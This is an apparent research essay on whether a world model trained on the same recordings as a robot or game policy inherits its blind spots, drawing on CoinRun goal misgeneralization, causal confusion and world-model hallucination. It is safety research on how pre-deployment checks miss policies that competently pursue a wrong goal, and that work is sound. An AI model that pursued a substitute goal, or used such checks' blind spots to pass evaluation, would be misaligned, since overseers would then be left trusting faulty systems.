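# Correlated blind spots between a policy and a world model trained on the same data

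## Checking a policy inside a learned world model, and why shared data is a worry

A world model is a learned simulator. Its developers train it on recordings of an environment, such as a video game or a robot's workbench, until it can predict the next sensor readings from earlier readings and the machine's actions. Robotics groups already use world models to test control systems without tying up hardware. A more ambitious use, and the one that matters for AI safety, is to run a trained control system inside the world model and look for signs that it has learned the wrong goal before it is deployed. But the control system and the world model may have learned from the same recordings. If something in those recordings misled the control system, it may have misled the world model too, and then the check will pass systems it should reject.

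### The loop

A policy is a trained system that chooses actions, such as joint movements, based on observations, such as camera images. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of observations, actions and rewards, where a reward is a number that scores a step. A world model predicts the next observation from past observations and actions. Many world models also have a reward head, which predicts the reward or whether the task succeeded. When a policy acts inside the world model instead of the real environment, it produces an imagined rollout, a trajectory in which every observation after the starting point is a prediction.

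Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, ran this loop at Google DeepMind for a two-armed robot at a table. The policy receives images from four cameras and a written instruction, such as to put a brown bar into the top pocket of a lunch bag, and outputs one second of motion. Veo, Google's video generator, which the team had fine-tuned on robot recordings, takes the current images and the commanded poses and generates what the four cameras would see. The policy uses those images to choose its next motion, and the loop repeats for eight seconds without moving a real arm. A person then watches the video and marks it as a success or a failure.

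Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *WorldFailBench* that an error in a generated image can change what the policy does next, because the policy reacts to these images. The scorer can be a person, the reward head, or a separate vision-language model, which reads images and text. *RoboWorld* (2026) uses a vision-language model to grade each imagined rollout on a scale from irrelevant behaviour through partial progress to success. That grader also caught some rollouts in which the world model had broken down, mostly when the robot touched an object and the object fell apart or changed shape, though the grader made mistakes too.

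The method ranks policies rather well. The DeepMind group compared eight versions of its policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and the world model put them in close to the right order, though its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. *PrimeSim* (2026) reports closer agreement between a world model and a conventional simulator. It tested eight policies, with true success rates from 29.3% to 85.0%, on 300 starting states each. The world model and the simulator ranked the policies in the same order, and their success rates differed by an average of 2.8 percentage points.

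A world model can rank policies well and still miss their faults. In an example from *WorldFailBench*, a robot collects cloth into a basket. When someone moves the basket, the robot's real success rate collapses, but the world model still predicts success. Anyone relying on the model's rollouts would wrongly conclude that the policy can handle the change.

### A coin that was always in the same place

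The standard example of a wrongly learned goal comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built it at OpenAI for a different purpose (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). The character starts at the far left, a single coin lies at the far right, and between them are obstacles that kill on contact. The only reward is for collecting the coin. A level ends when the character dies, gets the coin, or reaches 1,000 steps.

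Cobbe and colleagues tested how many levels a policy must train on before it can handle new ones. They found substantial overfitting with fewer than 4,000 training levels and some even with 16,000. The test levels were new, but they came from the same generator as the training levels, so the coin was at the far right in both. Testing on new levels could not have exposed a policy that had learned to run right and avoid hazards while ignoring the coin, even though such testing is normally a good precaution. That policy would have got a perfect score.

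In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a policy to reach a coin, using screen images as input. They trained it for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. In every training level, the coin sat at the right-hand end next to a wall. Touching it gave a reward of 10 and ended the episode, and nothing else gave a reward. The training data therefore contain no example of a character touching a coin and then carrying on. For the test, they put the coin at a random spot that the character could reach. The policy handled the obstacles as competently as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

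The policy could instead have learned either "run right" or "run to the wall", since both fit its behaviour. To tell these apart, the researchers built levels whose end wall lets the character through. The policy ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it, so it had learned to run right.

PPO also trains a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. In this experiment the critic shared its image-processing layers with the policy. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with the passable wall, however, the critic's estimate peaked just in front of the wall, while the policy kept going. Neither network relied on the coin, but they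 had learned different substitutes for it from the same experience.

The coin and the right-hand end are spuriously correlated, meaning that they go together in the training data but need not do so in use. The policy's behaviour is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a policy stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Langosco and colleagues formalised this to separate a wrong goal from incompetence. They compute two probabilities for a test trajectory τ. The first, p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), sums over possible reward functions R how likely τ would be for something pursuing R, weighted by how plausible R was beforehand. The second, p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), does the same for "devices" d, which are fixed rules from observations to actions with no aim. Goal misgeneralization occurs when test reward is low and p_agt is on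 average larger than p_dev. In a small grid world, paths that headed straight for the goal's old position were classed as goal-directed with probability 0.9999, compared with about 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorised route. The calculation is intractable in much larger environments, so CoinRun itself has to be judged by watching what the policy does.

Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), using a different training algorithm (V-MPO) and a network with memory, which Langosco's lacked. They averaged over ten training runs and tested on 1,000 episodes. Their policy also headed for the end of the level. Its score hardly changed when they made the coin invisible, so the coins it collected were ones it had bumped into on the way. The number of coins collected is therefore a poor measure of whether a policy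 is seeking them. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar comparison and found that their policy missed the coin slightly less often than a policy that ignored coins entirely would, so it may have kept a trace of the intended goal. Both groups found that varying the coin's position in training largely removes the fault.

These results are four years old and remain the textbook case. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses CoinRun to show that a correct reward does not guarantee a correct goal. Newer experiments use related settings. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a maze in which the cheese is normally in one corner. After 200 million steps, policies trained on randomly drawn levels did badly when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, even though some of their training levels had it away from the corner. Methods that pick out informative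 training levels did better in some cases. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses over 100 training pipelines and over 250 changed environments to test whether knowing the pipeline is enough to predict what a policy will pursue. A search found no 2025 or 2026 rerun of CoinRun itself.

### Searching imagined rollouts for wrong goals

Langosco and colleagues could find the fault because they already suspected it and because moving a coin in a video game is easy. With a household robot or a vehicle, developers may not suspect the fault, and changing the scene to test for it may be hard. The proposal is therefore to let the policy act in a world model across many imagined scenes, some strange or dangerous, and look for rollouts in which it competently does the wrong thing.

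*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes an early related method, which checks a learned reward function rather than a finished policy. The method generates imagined trajectories with a learned model of the environment, and a person labels them as good, unsafe or neutral. It then corrects the reward function and repeats the process, all before any deployment. The method includes trajectories that the current reward function rates highly, so that the person can spot high ratings for bad behaviour, and trajectories that several copies of the reward function rate differently.

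Reddy and colleagues use the trolley problem to illustrate why this helps. Suppose that in every common situation either one track is empty or the current track has fewer people on it than the other. Someone who counts lives and someone who refuses to divert the trolley onto a bystander would then label all of these situations identically. Only an unusual scene, with more people on the current track and still some on the other, shows which of them is doing the labelling. This is the same problem as the coin example, and the remedy is to generate the scene that the ordinary data leave out. Reddy and colleagues gave their environment model a fair chance of doing so by training it on the trajectories of randomly acting policies, which visited a wide variety of states.

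*Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) searches a learned generator of game and driving scenes for situations in which a trained policy does badly. The generator's training gives extra weight to the parts of a scene that matter to the policy under test. This avoids meaningless images but looks risky in hindsight, because it puts the least weight on details the policy ignores, such as a coin, and the generator may leave them out.

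In the fullest recent attempt, Choromanski and colleagues at DeepMind edited photographs of real scenes to add unfamiliar objects or hazards, then started imagined rollouts from the edited pictures. In these rollouts, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy moved toward a banana, a more familiar object. When told to grab a red block quickly, it drove its gripper into contact with a person's hand, and when told to close a laptop, it closed it on a pair of scissors. The group then staged the hazardous scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved as predicted. The banana case is fairly close to catching a wrongly learned goal in an imagined rollout, though the policy may merely have failed to recognise the brush.

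Veo was trained on an enormous amount of general video before any robot data, so it could generate brushes and soft toys that were not in the policy's training data.

### The objection, strong and weak

A world model trained from scratch on the CoinRun trajectories, then used to check the CoinRun policy, would lack that outside knowledge. In all of those trajectories, the coin is beside the end wall and the reward arrives there. Without a starting image, the world model will generate levels with the coin at the end. If it is given a starting image with the coin halfway along, the coin may fade from the generated frames, or it may stay in place while the model still predicts the reward at the wall. The policy runs to the right, the reward head indicates success, and the tester sees nothing wrong.

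A policy's blind spot is a kind of situation it handles wrongly, and a checker's blind spot is a kind of fault it fails to reveal. The strong form of the objection is that a world model trained on the same data as the policy has the same blind spots, while the weak form is only that sharing data makes this more likely.

The difference between the strong and weak forms is clearer in symbols. Suppose we draw at random a kind of situation that the policy might meet in use. Let F be the event that the policy handles it wrongly, and M the event that the world model gets it wrong in a way that would hide such a mistake. P(M | F) is then the miss probability, the chance that the check fails to reveal a fault that is present, averaged over faults. Under the strong form, this probability is 1 for every fault that stems from a correlation in the shared data. Under the weak form, the failures are correlated,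 meaning that P(M | F) is greater than P(M), or equivalently that P(F and M) exceeds P(F) × P(M). The two then fail on the same cases more often than their separate failure rates would predict. Attributing this to the shared data also requires a comparison with a world model trained on other data, because two systems can fail together when some situations are hard for both.

No published work seems to state either form outright, though several come close. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a Stanford policy brief by Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026), warns against using one learned model both to train a system and to judge it. If the model understates the risk of skidding in rain, a car trained in it may learn to drive too fast and then score well when the same model tests it. In this example the world model's error causes the policy's error, whereas in the coin case both errors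 come from the shared data.

*Influence-Augmented Local Simulators* (2022) describes how a learned part of a traffic simulator can pick up a correlation created by the policy that gathered the data. When that policy sets traffic lights at random, queues build up and link the state of the lights to cars arriving from outside the junction. A predictor may use that link as a shortcut, which fails once a better policy clears the queues. *MiraBench* (2026) compares a recording of a robot failing to lift a milk carton with a world model's version of the same episode, in which the lift succeeds with no visual flaws. The paper's explanation is that the world model had seen mostly successful manipulations in training and produced the usual outcome. Predicting success for actions that fail in reality is called optimism, and it is the wrong bias for a model used to check policies.

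The best argument for the strong form starts from Shah and colleagues' general account of misgeneralization. Training picks one function out of a large family by its score on the training data. If two functions both score well there but differ elsewhere, the data do not determine which one training picks. Shah and colleagues say this applies to any learning system, so it applies to a world model. The trajectories that allowed the policy to learn "run right" also allow a reward head to learn "reward at the wall".

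But shared data does not guarantee a shared blind spot. On the same account, which of the possible functions a model learns depends on the inductive biases of the model and the training method (their built-in leanings towards some solutions over others) and on accidents such as the random starting weights. Two learners can therefore resolve the same ambiguity differently. Langosco's policy and critic did so to some extent, since the policy learned to go right and the critic learned to value the wall. But both ignored the coin, and so did the policies of two research groups that used different algorithms and networks. The inductive biases of neural networks apparently align often enough to cause concern. It is unclear how far this applies to world models, because a world model has to predict the whole picture, including the coin, while a policy only has to act.

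Evidence from actual world models is thin. The closest practical case to the conditions of the strong form is in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026), which examined a published world model for the ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The recording released with the model covers 200 seconds of trotting on flat ground, and the robot never falls. A separate network inside the world model predicts foot contacts and the end of an episode, and an imagined rollout contains a fall only if that network predicts one. If the network were trained on this recording alone, it would have had no examples of a fall, which is a serious gap for testing a walking robot. The policies that Singh trained inside newly built world models all fell or stood still when they ran in a separate physics simulator. This is consistent with the worry but doesn't prove it, because a world model can mislead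 a policy in many other ways. The study also covers only one robot, entirely in simulation, and the policies learned inside the world models, so they had more in common with those models than a shared set of recordings.

*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) provides a counterexample. Its world model was fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations from one robot dataset, yet it generated realistic failures in which the robot stopped short of its target or drifted away after contact. The model's earlier training data may have contained failures, and clumsy failures like these may be easier to generate than a smooth run towards the wrong goal. Even so, many cases like this would rule out a universal claim. The strong form probably holds only for particular faults under particular conditions, such as when a world model is trained from scratch on data in which the two features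 always occur together.

CoinRun would be the obvious place to test this. A world model could be trained only on levels with the coin at the end, then started from an image with the coin in the middle to see whether a rollout of the misguided policy reveals the policy's error. Literature searches found no published experiment that does this. The closest match is *Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments* (2025), which trained world models on CoinRun recordings from a randomly acting player and from a trained one to study what the trained player's data add to the predictions.

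The following sections therefore test the weak form. It is the harder of the two to refute. It is also more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a check, because testing it means estimating how much higher the miss probability is when the policy and world model share their data, and finding what lowers it.

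## Listing what the training data cannot tell apart

A tester can learn a good deal about where a policy and a world model are likely to fail together by examining the recordings both were trained on, before generating any imagined rollouts. The tester lists pairs of features that occur together whenever the reward arrives, then counts the trajectories in which one feature occurs without the other. These trajectories are the separating data. If there are none, neither model can learn from the recordings which feature matters and which only accompanies it.

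### The list for CoinRun

CoinRun is simple enough to work through by hand. The table lists five rules that a reward head might learn for when the 10 points arrive, and compares each with the training trajectories. The last column shows whether a policy would lose any training reward by pursuing what the rule describes.

| 10 points when the character... | Training trajectories that contradict the rule | Would a policy pursuing this lose training reward? |
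|---|---|---|
| touches the coin | None | No |
| reaches the end wall | None | No |
| ends the level in any way | Every death and every timeout | Yes, it could jump into a hazard |
| survives for a fixed number of steps | Any two levels that took different times to complete | Yes, it could stand still |
| moves to the right | Almost all, since most steps to the right earn nothing | No |

The rules about the coin and the wall agree at every recorded step. When the character dies or runs out of time, both predict zero throughout, and when it completes the level, both predict 10 at the last step. The reward head's training loss adds up a penalty for each gap between its prediction and the recorded reward, so two rules that make the same predictions get the same loss, whatever the penalty formula.

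In the bottom row, the recorded rewards rule out "moves to the right" for the reward head, which has to reproduce them, but not for the policy, which only has to behave well. If two rules give the same reward at every step of every trajectory that the training levels allow, the same behaviour is best under both, so the policy's training doesn't favour either. But two rules can also share the same best behaviour while giving different rewards, so the policy has more ways to go wrong. This may partly explain why the CoinRun policy learned to run right while its critic, which also has to predict reward, learned to assign high value to the wall. Langosco and colleagues attribute the difference to inductive biases.

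*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* formalizes the count for policies. It defines a level as distinguishing if some policy is optimal for the substitute goal but not for the true one, and as non-distinguishing otherwise. The share of training levels that are distinguishing is α, which was 0 in Langosco's main CoinRun experiment.

Real recordings are harder to go through because no level generator lists their features. *CUPID* (2025) describes a robot that had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, a white background coincided with the horizontal pull, which someone compiling the list would have had to think to check. When the robot faced a stacked book against a white background, it often pulled horizontally anyway and the top book fell. It succeeded only 44% of the time.

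### Why held-out recordings do not help

Developers normally check for bad fits by testing on held-out recordings. That fails here because the misleading pair also occurs together in those recordings. The idea comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), a study of policies trained to copy an expert's actions. In its hypothetical example, a network learns to drive from camera images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, so it matches the recordings very well but fails on the road. The same network drives properly with the dashboard masked.

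The experiments in "Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" added a marker of the previous action to several standard control tasks, to test whether seeing it would harm a policy trained by imitation. All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out expert data, but those that could see the marker needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those that could not, or never did. In the video game Pong, a policy that saw the marker had lower held-out error but also a lower score in play. The paper also cites another group's results from simulated driving, where a network that saw the car's recent path predicted the expert better than one that did not. The network that saw the path drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38).

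De Haan and colleagues start their remedy by listing every possible explanation of the expert's action. Each of n features either is or is not a cause, so there are 2ⁿ explanations. They train one network that can act on any of them, then either ask the expert about situations where the explanations imply different actions or try the resulting policies in the environment. With 20 features there are about a million explanations but only 190 pairs of features, so listing the pairs is a practical shortcut. It will miss cases where a feature can be predicted only from two others together.

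### How many separating trajectories are enough

A pair can still be unsafe when its count is above zero, as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves for policies. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. A policy that pursues the substitute goal perfectly loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α, the share of distinguishing levels. If α ≤ ε, training may stop at that policy. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but does not give its probability.

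In the same paper's experiments with randomly drawn training levels, policies kept pursuing the wrong goal in two of the three environments until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the third, where a dish usually marks the position of the cheese, 1% was enough. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of levels greatly reduced the fault in CoinRun. They also ran a maze experiment in which the cheese could lie anywhere within a region around one corner. The policy kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large.

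Based on these figures, a tester should be wary of any pair that separates in fewer than about one level in ten. This is only a rough guide, because the thresholds come from policies in simple games and a reward head may need more or less separating data.

### Correlations the agent can break and correlations it cannot

The reason two features are correlated also matters, because it determines who can separate them. Sometimes the agent's own habits create the correlation, which Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. In one example, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze, indicating which of two goals at the far end is worth +1. The other is worth -1. Once the agent always takes the upper route after green and the lower route after purple, it can forget the signal and choose a goal based on its position. Suau et al. trained agents with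 PPO, then added a patch of ice that slid them from one route to the other, and the agents could no longer pick the right goal.

To define this, let Φ(s) be the part of the state s that the agent still uses, in this case its position. The policy π confounds Φ if, for some state and some action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a).

The left side is the reward when the agent has reached that position in its usual way. On the right side, do(·) means putting the agent in that position regardless of how it would normally get there. At the green goal, the left side is always +1, while the right side can be +1 or −1, depending on the signal. The definition also covers the same mismatch in predictions of the next state. World models make these predictions, so one trained only on habitual trajectories could also fail to account for the signal.

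Older data can preserve the distinction. Suau and colleagues also trained agents with DQN, an algorithm that learns from stored past experience. These agents handled the ice when the store held 100,000 steps, but got worse over time when it held only the last 10,000. Replacing a fifth of PPO's actions with random ones also prevented the failure in this maze, but was not enough in a corridor task where the agent normally picks up a key before walking to a door.

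The policy and the world model may not learn from the same data even when both draw on the same training run. PPO learns only from its latest trajectories, whereas a developer might train the world model on everything recorded since training began. That log includes early trajectories from when the policy was still exploring, so the world model could retain a distinction that the policy has lost, unless the developer kept only the finished policy's runs. This is an inference from the DQN results, as Suau and colleagues did not train world models. If it is right, testers should do the count twice, once for the whole log and once for the last stretch of the policy's training.

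Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, found a similar problem in a learned model of a grid world where food restores health and keys open chests. They fitted a linear model that predicts features such as health from the features one step earlier. On maps where the agent usually had a key by the time it reached the food, the model learned that keys improve health. The agent can break this correlation by using its key on a chest before eating. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) warns that models trained on expert demonstrations can make the same error, attributing a change in the environment to something that merely accompanied it.

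Random behaviour very rarely led Volodin's model to the right answer on these maps, even though a random agent must sometimes eat without a key. The food sensor was noisy and sometimes showed food in empty cells, so "food and a key" predicted health better than food alone. Volodin and colleagues explain the trade-off with a smaller example that has two features. One is a genuine but noisy sign of reward and fails with probability p. The other is spurious. It works perfectly on the easy route to the reward but fails on a hard route that needs n correct choices in a row. An agent choosing at random between two actions completes the hard route about 2⁻ⁿ of the time. The prediction error is therefore about p for a model that relies on the genuine feature and about 2⁻ⁿ for one that relies on the spurious feature. With 1% noise, the spurious feature fits better once the hard route needs about seven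 choices. Rewarding the agent for making the model's predictions fail worked better and led it to eat without a key.

In CoinRun, by contrast, no way of playing can separate the coin from the wall, because the level generator places the coin and the character cannot move it. Random play adds deaths and timeouts, which help to eliminate other rules in the table, but every coin in the recordings is still next to a wall. Only changed levels or recordings from elsewhere can provide data that separates the two.

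An agent can break only the correlations that its actions can affect. A robot arm can move a cup away from its usual shelf but cannot repaint the wall behind it. It is useful to record whether the agent can break the correlation in each pair on the list, because more exploration may fix the problem if it can and would be wasted if it cannot.

### When each situation was seen with only one action

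An action can itself be one of the features that the data fail to separate. In a set of expert demonstrations, each situation may appear with only one action, the one the expert chose. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, prove a simple result about such data. Let each of n records contain a context xᵢ (the observations so far and the task), an action aᵢ, and an outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A predictor f(x, a) gives a score for how likely success is. Its average loss is

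L(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ, aᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ is the logistic loss, a standard penalty that is largest for confident mistakes.

By Proposition 1, if the context determines every recorded action, so that aᵢ = π(xᵢ) for some function π, then for every predictor f there is a predictor h that ignores the action and has the same loss, L(h) = L(f).

To prove it, define h(x) = f(x, π(x)). For every record, h(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ, π(xᵢ)) = f(xᵢ, aᵢ). Since f and h give the same score on each record, they have the same loss on each record and the same average loss.

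The proof works for any two inputs where one determines the other throughout the data, and it does not depend on the logistic formula. Replacing the context with "reached the wall" and the action with "touched the coin" gives the argument for equal fit in CoinRun.

A world model that ignores actions would be useless for checking a policy, because it would predict the same ending whether the policy grips a cup or drops it. If most of the recordings are successes, that ending will usually be a success. This may be one source of the optimism described earlier, and Xu and colleagues found that released robot world models responded only weakly to changes in the actions.

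Collecting more data of the same kind does not solve the problem. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, assumes unlimited demonstrations and perfect training. Even then, for some sets of two-action environments, any method that learns only from the demonstrations must fall short of the best possible result in at least one environment. A single informative trial of an action can remove the shortfall.

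Yu also warns that data with several actions per situation can still be misleading if the demonstrator chose between them using information missing from the recording. For example, if a human operator grips harder when they feel an object slip, hard grips will be associated with dropped objects in the recordings, and counting the actions will not show why.

### What Proposition 1 leaves open

Xu and colleagues note that their result shows only that a predictor can fit the data while ignoring the action, not that a trained network will. A network uses the same parameters for many situations, so what it learns about an action in one may carry over to another. Regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions, may also affect the outcome. Finally, the proof uses a simplified training objective, while world models in practice are trained on others.

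Proposition 1 also has limited significance because, taken literally, it applies to almost any robot dataset, good or bad. Camera images hardly ever repeat exactly, and if every context is unique, some function π always maps contexts to actions, even if the robot acted at random. In practice, it matters whether the data contain very similar situations with different actions, and whether the network treats those situations as similar.

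A second proposition in the same paper applies to data with m pairs of records in which the same context appears with two actions, one that succeeds and one that fails. A predictor that ignores the action must give both records in a pair the same score u. Their combined loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵘ) + log(1 + eᵘ), which has a minimum of 2 log 2, or about 1.39, at u = 0, where the predictor gives each outcome a 50% chance. Averaged over all n records, the predictor's loss is therefore at least (2m/n) log 2 plus the lowest possible contribution from the other records. A predictor that uses the action can in principle bring the loss on these pairs close to zero.

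The penalty is proportional to the share of matched pairs. Ten pairs in 1,000 records add about 0.014 to the average loss, so training might still produce a simpler solution that incurs the penalty. Exact pairs are also hard to obtain outside a simulator, because a real robot never starts from exactly the same state twice.

### What this means for the strong objection

The equal-fit argument supports only part of the strong objection. When features always occur together in the training data, neither the policy nor the world model can learn from that data which one matters, but the two models may still rely on different features.

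Suppose a policy has learned the wrong feature, and training leads the world model to the same wrong feature with probability q. If the random factors in the two training runs are independent, and the tester tries a scene that separates the features, q is roughly the probability that the test misses this fault. The strong form requires q to be 1 for every such pair. Equal fit to the data implies only that nothing in the data pushes q towards zero.

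Experiments on policies suggest that the answer varies a lot from pair to pair. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched the original goal's colour, in 89% of cases. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version. They found that the agents recognised the goal through one particular colour channel, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Changing only the random seed, which sets the random numbers used in training, could change an agent's preference. Since two copies of the same network can disagree when only the seed differs, a policy and a world model trained on the same data can disagree too.

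Details of the training method can matter too. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) compared agents trained on raw estimates of future reward with agents trained on the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the average for the situation. In three simple environments, only the agents trained on raw estimates failed when forced off their usual path. The advantage gives more weight to rare combinations of situation and action, which weakens correlations that come from habit. The comparison is an imperfect test of the objection because each agent gathered its own experience.

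CoinRun itself provides the main evidence on the other side. Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour with several random seeds, so the policy's preference for running right does not look like an accident. They expect networks to learn a substitute goal when it is simpler than the intended one or gives more frequent feedback, and running right has both advantages for a policy. For a reward head, however, the coin and the wall are both in view when the reward arrives, and neither is obviously easier to use. The reward head could therefore learn to predict reward from the coin, even though the policy learned to run right.

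## Finding which parts of the world model inherit the correlation

A tester can use the list of inseparable features to identify mistakes that the policy and the world model might share. Whether the world model hides the policy's mistake depends on how each part of the model handles a scene that isn't in the recordings. For CoinRun, a tester could try a level with the coin halfway along, played by the policy that runs right.

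In most world models that generate images, an encoder compresses each image into a set of numbers called a code, a dynamics model predicts the next code from earlier codes and actions, and a decoder turns codes back into images. A reward head usually predicts reward from the codes or the dynamics model's internal numbers, not from the decoded images, so the video and the predicted reward can disagree. The tester also needs starting scenes, which could come from the recordings, the world model itself or a person with an image editor.

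A check that relies on the reward head exposes the fault only if four things go right. A starting scene must have the coin in the middle, the encoder must keep it there, the dynamics model must show the character jumping over it and running on, and the reward head must predict no reward at the wall. If each step has a 90% chance of going right once the earlier ones have, the check exposes the fault about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The table gives the four possible results.

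| Result | What happens in the rollout | Where the problem lies | Would a person watching the video catch the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rollout shows the fault | The character jumps over the coin and runs to the wall, and the reward head predicts no reward | Nowhere | Yes |
| The rollout shows the fault but scores it as a success | The video is the same, but the reward head predicts 10 points at the wall | Reward head | Yes, if the person ignores the predicted reward |
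| The scene never arises | The coin is at the end of every level and the policy gets it | Source of starting scenes | No, because every video shows a success |
| The world model corrupts the scene | The coin vanishes, moves to the wall, or ends up in the character's hands when it should have been left behind | Encoder or dynamics model | Only if the change is visible, for example if the coin fades partway through |

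Replacing the reward head with a person therefore fully deals with only one of the three ways to miss the fault.

### Starting scenes

If the tester starts every rollout from a recorded image, the coin will always be at the end. Generating the starting images with the world model is unlikely to help, because its training favours scenes like the recorded ones. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this for models that generate images from statistically independent codes. A model with a separate code for each real feature would generate every combination of features, including ones that never occur in the data, so it would fit the data less well than a model whose codes mix the correlated features. So the better a generator fits the CoinRun recordings, the less often it will put a coin in the middle.

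In *Seeing is not Believing*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a simulated robot arm that had to lift a cube. The cube was green on the left of the table and red on the right. They trained a model to predict the next state from the current state and action, using numbers such as position and colour instead of images. When they generated new trajectories with the model, the cube was still green on the left and red on the right.

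To break the link, Ding and colleagues replaced one feature of a recorded state with its value from another state, chosen to differ a lot in that feature and little in the others. An ordinary prediction model then produced both colours on both sides, but the cubes no longer followed realistic paths. A second model, which also learned which inputs affect which outputs and was penalised for using inputs it didn't need, mixed the colours and kept the paths realistic. On a scale where 1 is a standard algorithm's score in the normal environment, policies trained partly on the second model's data scored 0.98 when the colours swapped sides, compared with 0.58 for the standard algorithm. The tasks are small and involve no images, but the results show that changing the starting scene is of limited use if the rest of the model handles it badly.

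When the starting scene is an image, the tester can edit it, as the DeepMind group did with photographs of robot scenes. Before generating any rollouts, it is worth counting how many starting scenes separate each pair on the list. If none do, a high success rate gives no evidence about that pair. Even a search steered towards rare scenes can find only what its generator can produce.

### The encoder

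Once the tester supplies an image with the coin in the middle, the encoder has to preserve the coin. A world model may do this better than the policy because its training penalises it for leaving out any part of the image.

A policy may fail to represent an object that is visible in its input. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues trained a CoinRun policy with the coin at the end of each level, then moved the coin. They also trained two helpers to decide at each step whether the policy or an expert policy trained on the changed levels should act. One helper received the raw image and called in the expert on 11.4% of steps when a coin was present and on none when it was absent. The other received only the policy's internal features and called in the expert on 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges,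 regardless of where the coin was. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the policy's features don't represent the coin at all. The coin is visible in the image, so a world model could in principle represent it even if the policy doesn't.

But the coin is small, which Trinh and colleagues mention as a possible reason why an anomaly detector working on raw images was little help in finding misplaced coins. A world model trained to minimise pixel-by-pixel error also incurs little penalty for drawing the coin badly, because the coin covers few pixels.

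The more serious objection is that an encoder can compress features that predict one another into one. In the CoinRun recordings, the end wall always has a coin beside it, so the decoder can draw both from a code that records only the wall, without adding any reconstruction error on the training images. If the coin were instead in the middle of the level, such an encoder could drop it, and the decoder could then draw a new one at the wall.

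Träuble and colleagues tested how far this happens in 4,260 encoder-decoder image models. In one set of images, they correlated object size with viewing angle, then scored how hard the two features were to separate in each model's codes (higher is harder). Under the strongest correlation, the average score for size and angle was 0.38, while the median for uncorrelated pairs was 0.09. Without the correlation, size and angle scored 0.08. The effect was much smaller in two other sets of images, at 0.17 against 0.13 and 0.20 against 0.16.

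Träuble and colleagues took one of the models that had mixed size and angle in its codes and gave it combinations that had zero probability in training, such as a large object at a small angle. The model reconstructed them correctly. This is the best direct evidence that a world model could preserve a misplaced coin, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers had picked the model with the best separation score out of 180. Their training data also included slightly different sizes at the same angle, so the model had to encode the difference, whereas the coin and the wall are perfectly correlated.

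*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) shows what a failure at this stage looks like. Hansen and Wang trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks, including robot manipulation, mazes and arcade games, and kept 10 more tasks for testing. The full dataset has 427 hours of video, with recorded actions and rewards. They use "hallucination" for output that looks plausible but differs from what would really happen, and divide it into three kinds by the stage at which it arises.

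In perceptual hallucination, the encoder and decoder change the scene before the dynamics model makes a prediction. Hansen and Wang's example is a maze with an unfamiliar layout. The reconstruction may place the player and goal correctly but show the walls of a maze from the training data. The dynamics model then predicts what would happen in the wrong maze. A reconstruction that moved a coin back to the end wall would be the same kind of error.

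Reconstruction quality fell from 38.3 decibels on familiar tasks to 17.3 on the new ones, roughly a hundredfold increase in squared error. The best of four ready-made encoder-decoder pairs, trained on far larger collections of images, scored about 36.5 on both, so the drop seems to come from the narrow training data and not from a general difficulty with the new images. The drop probably overstates the risk for CoinRun, because an entirely new game is a much bigger change than a moved coin.

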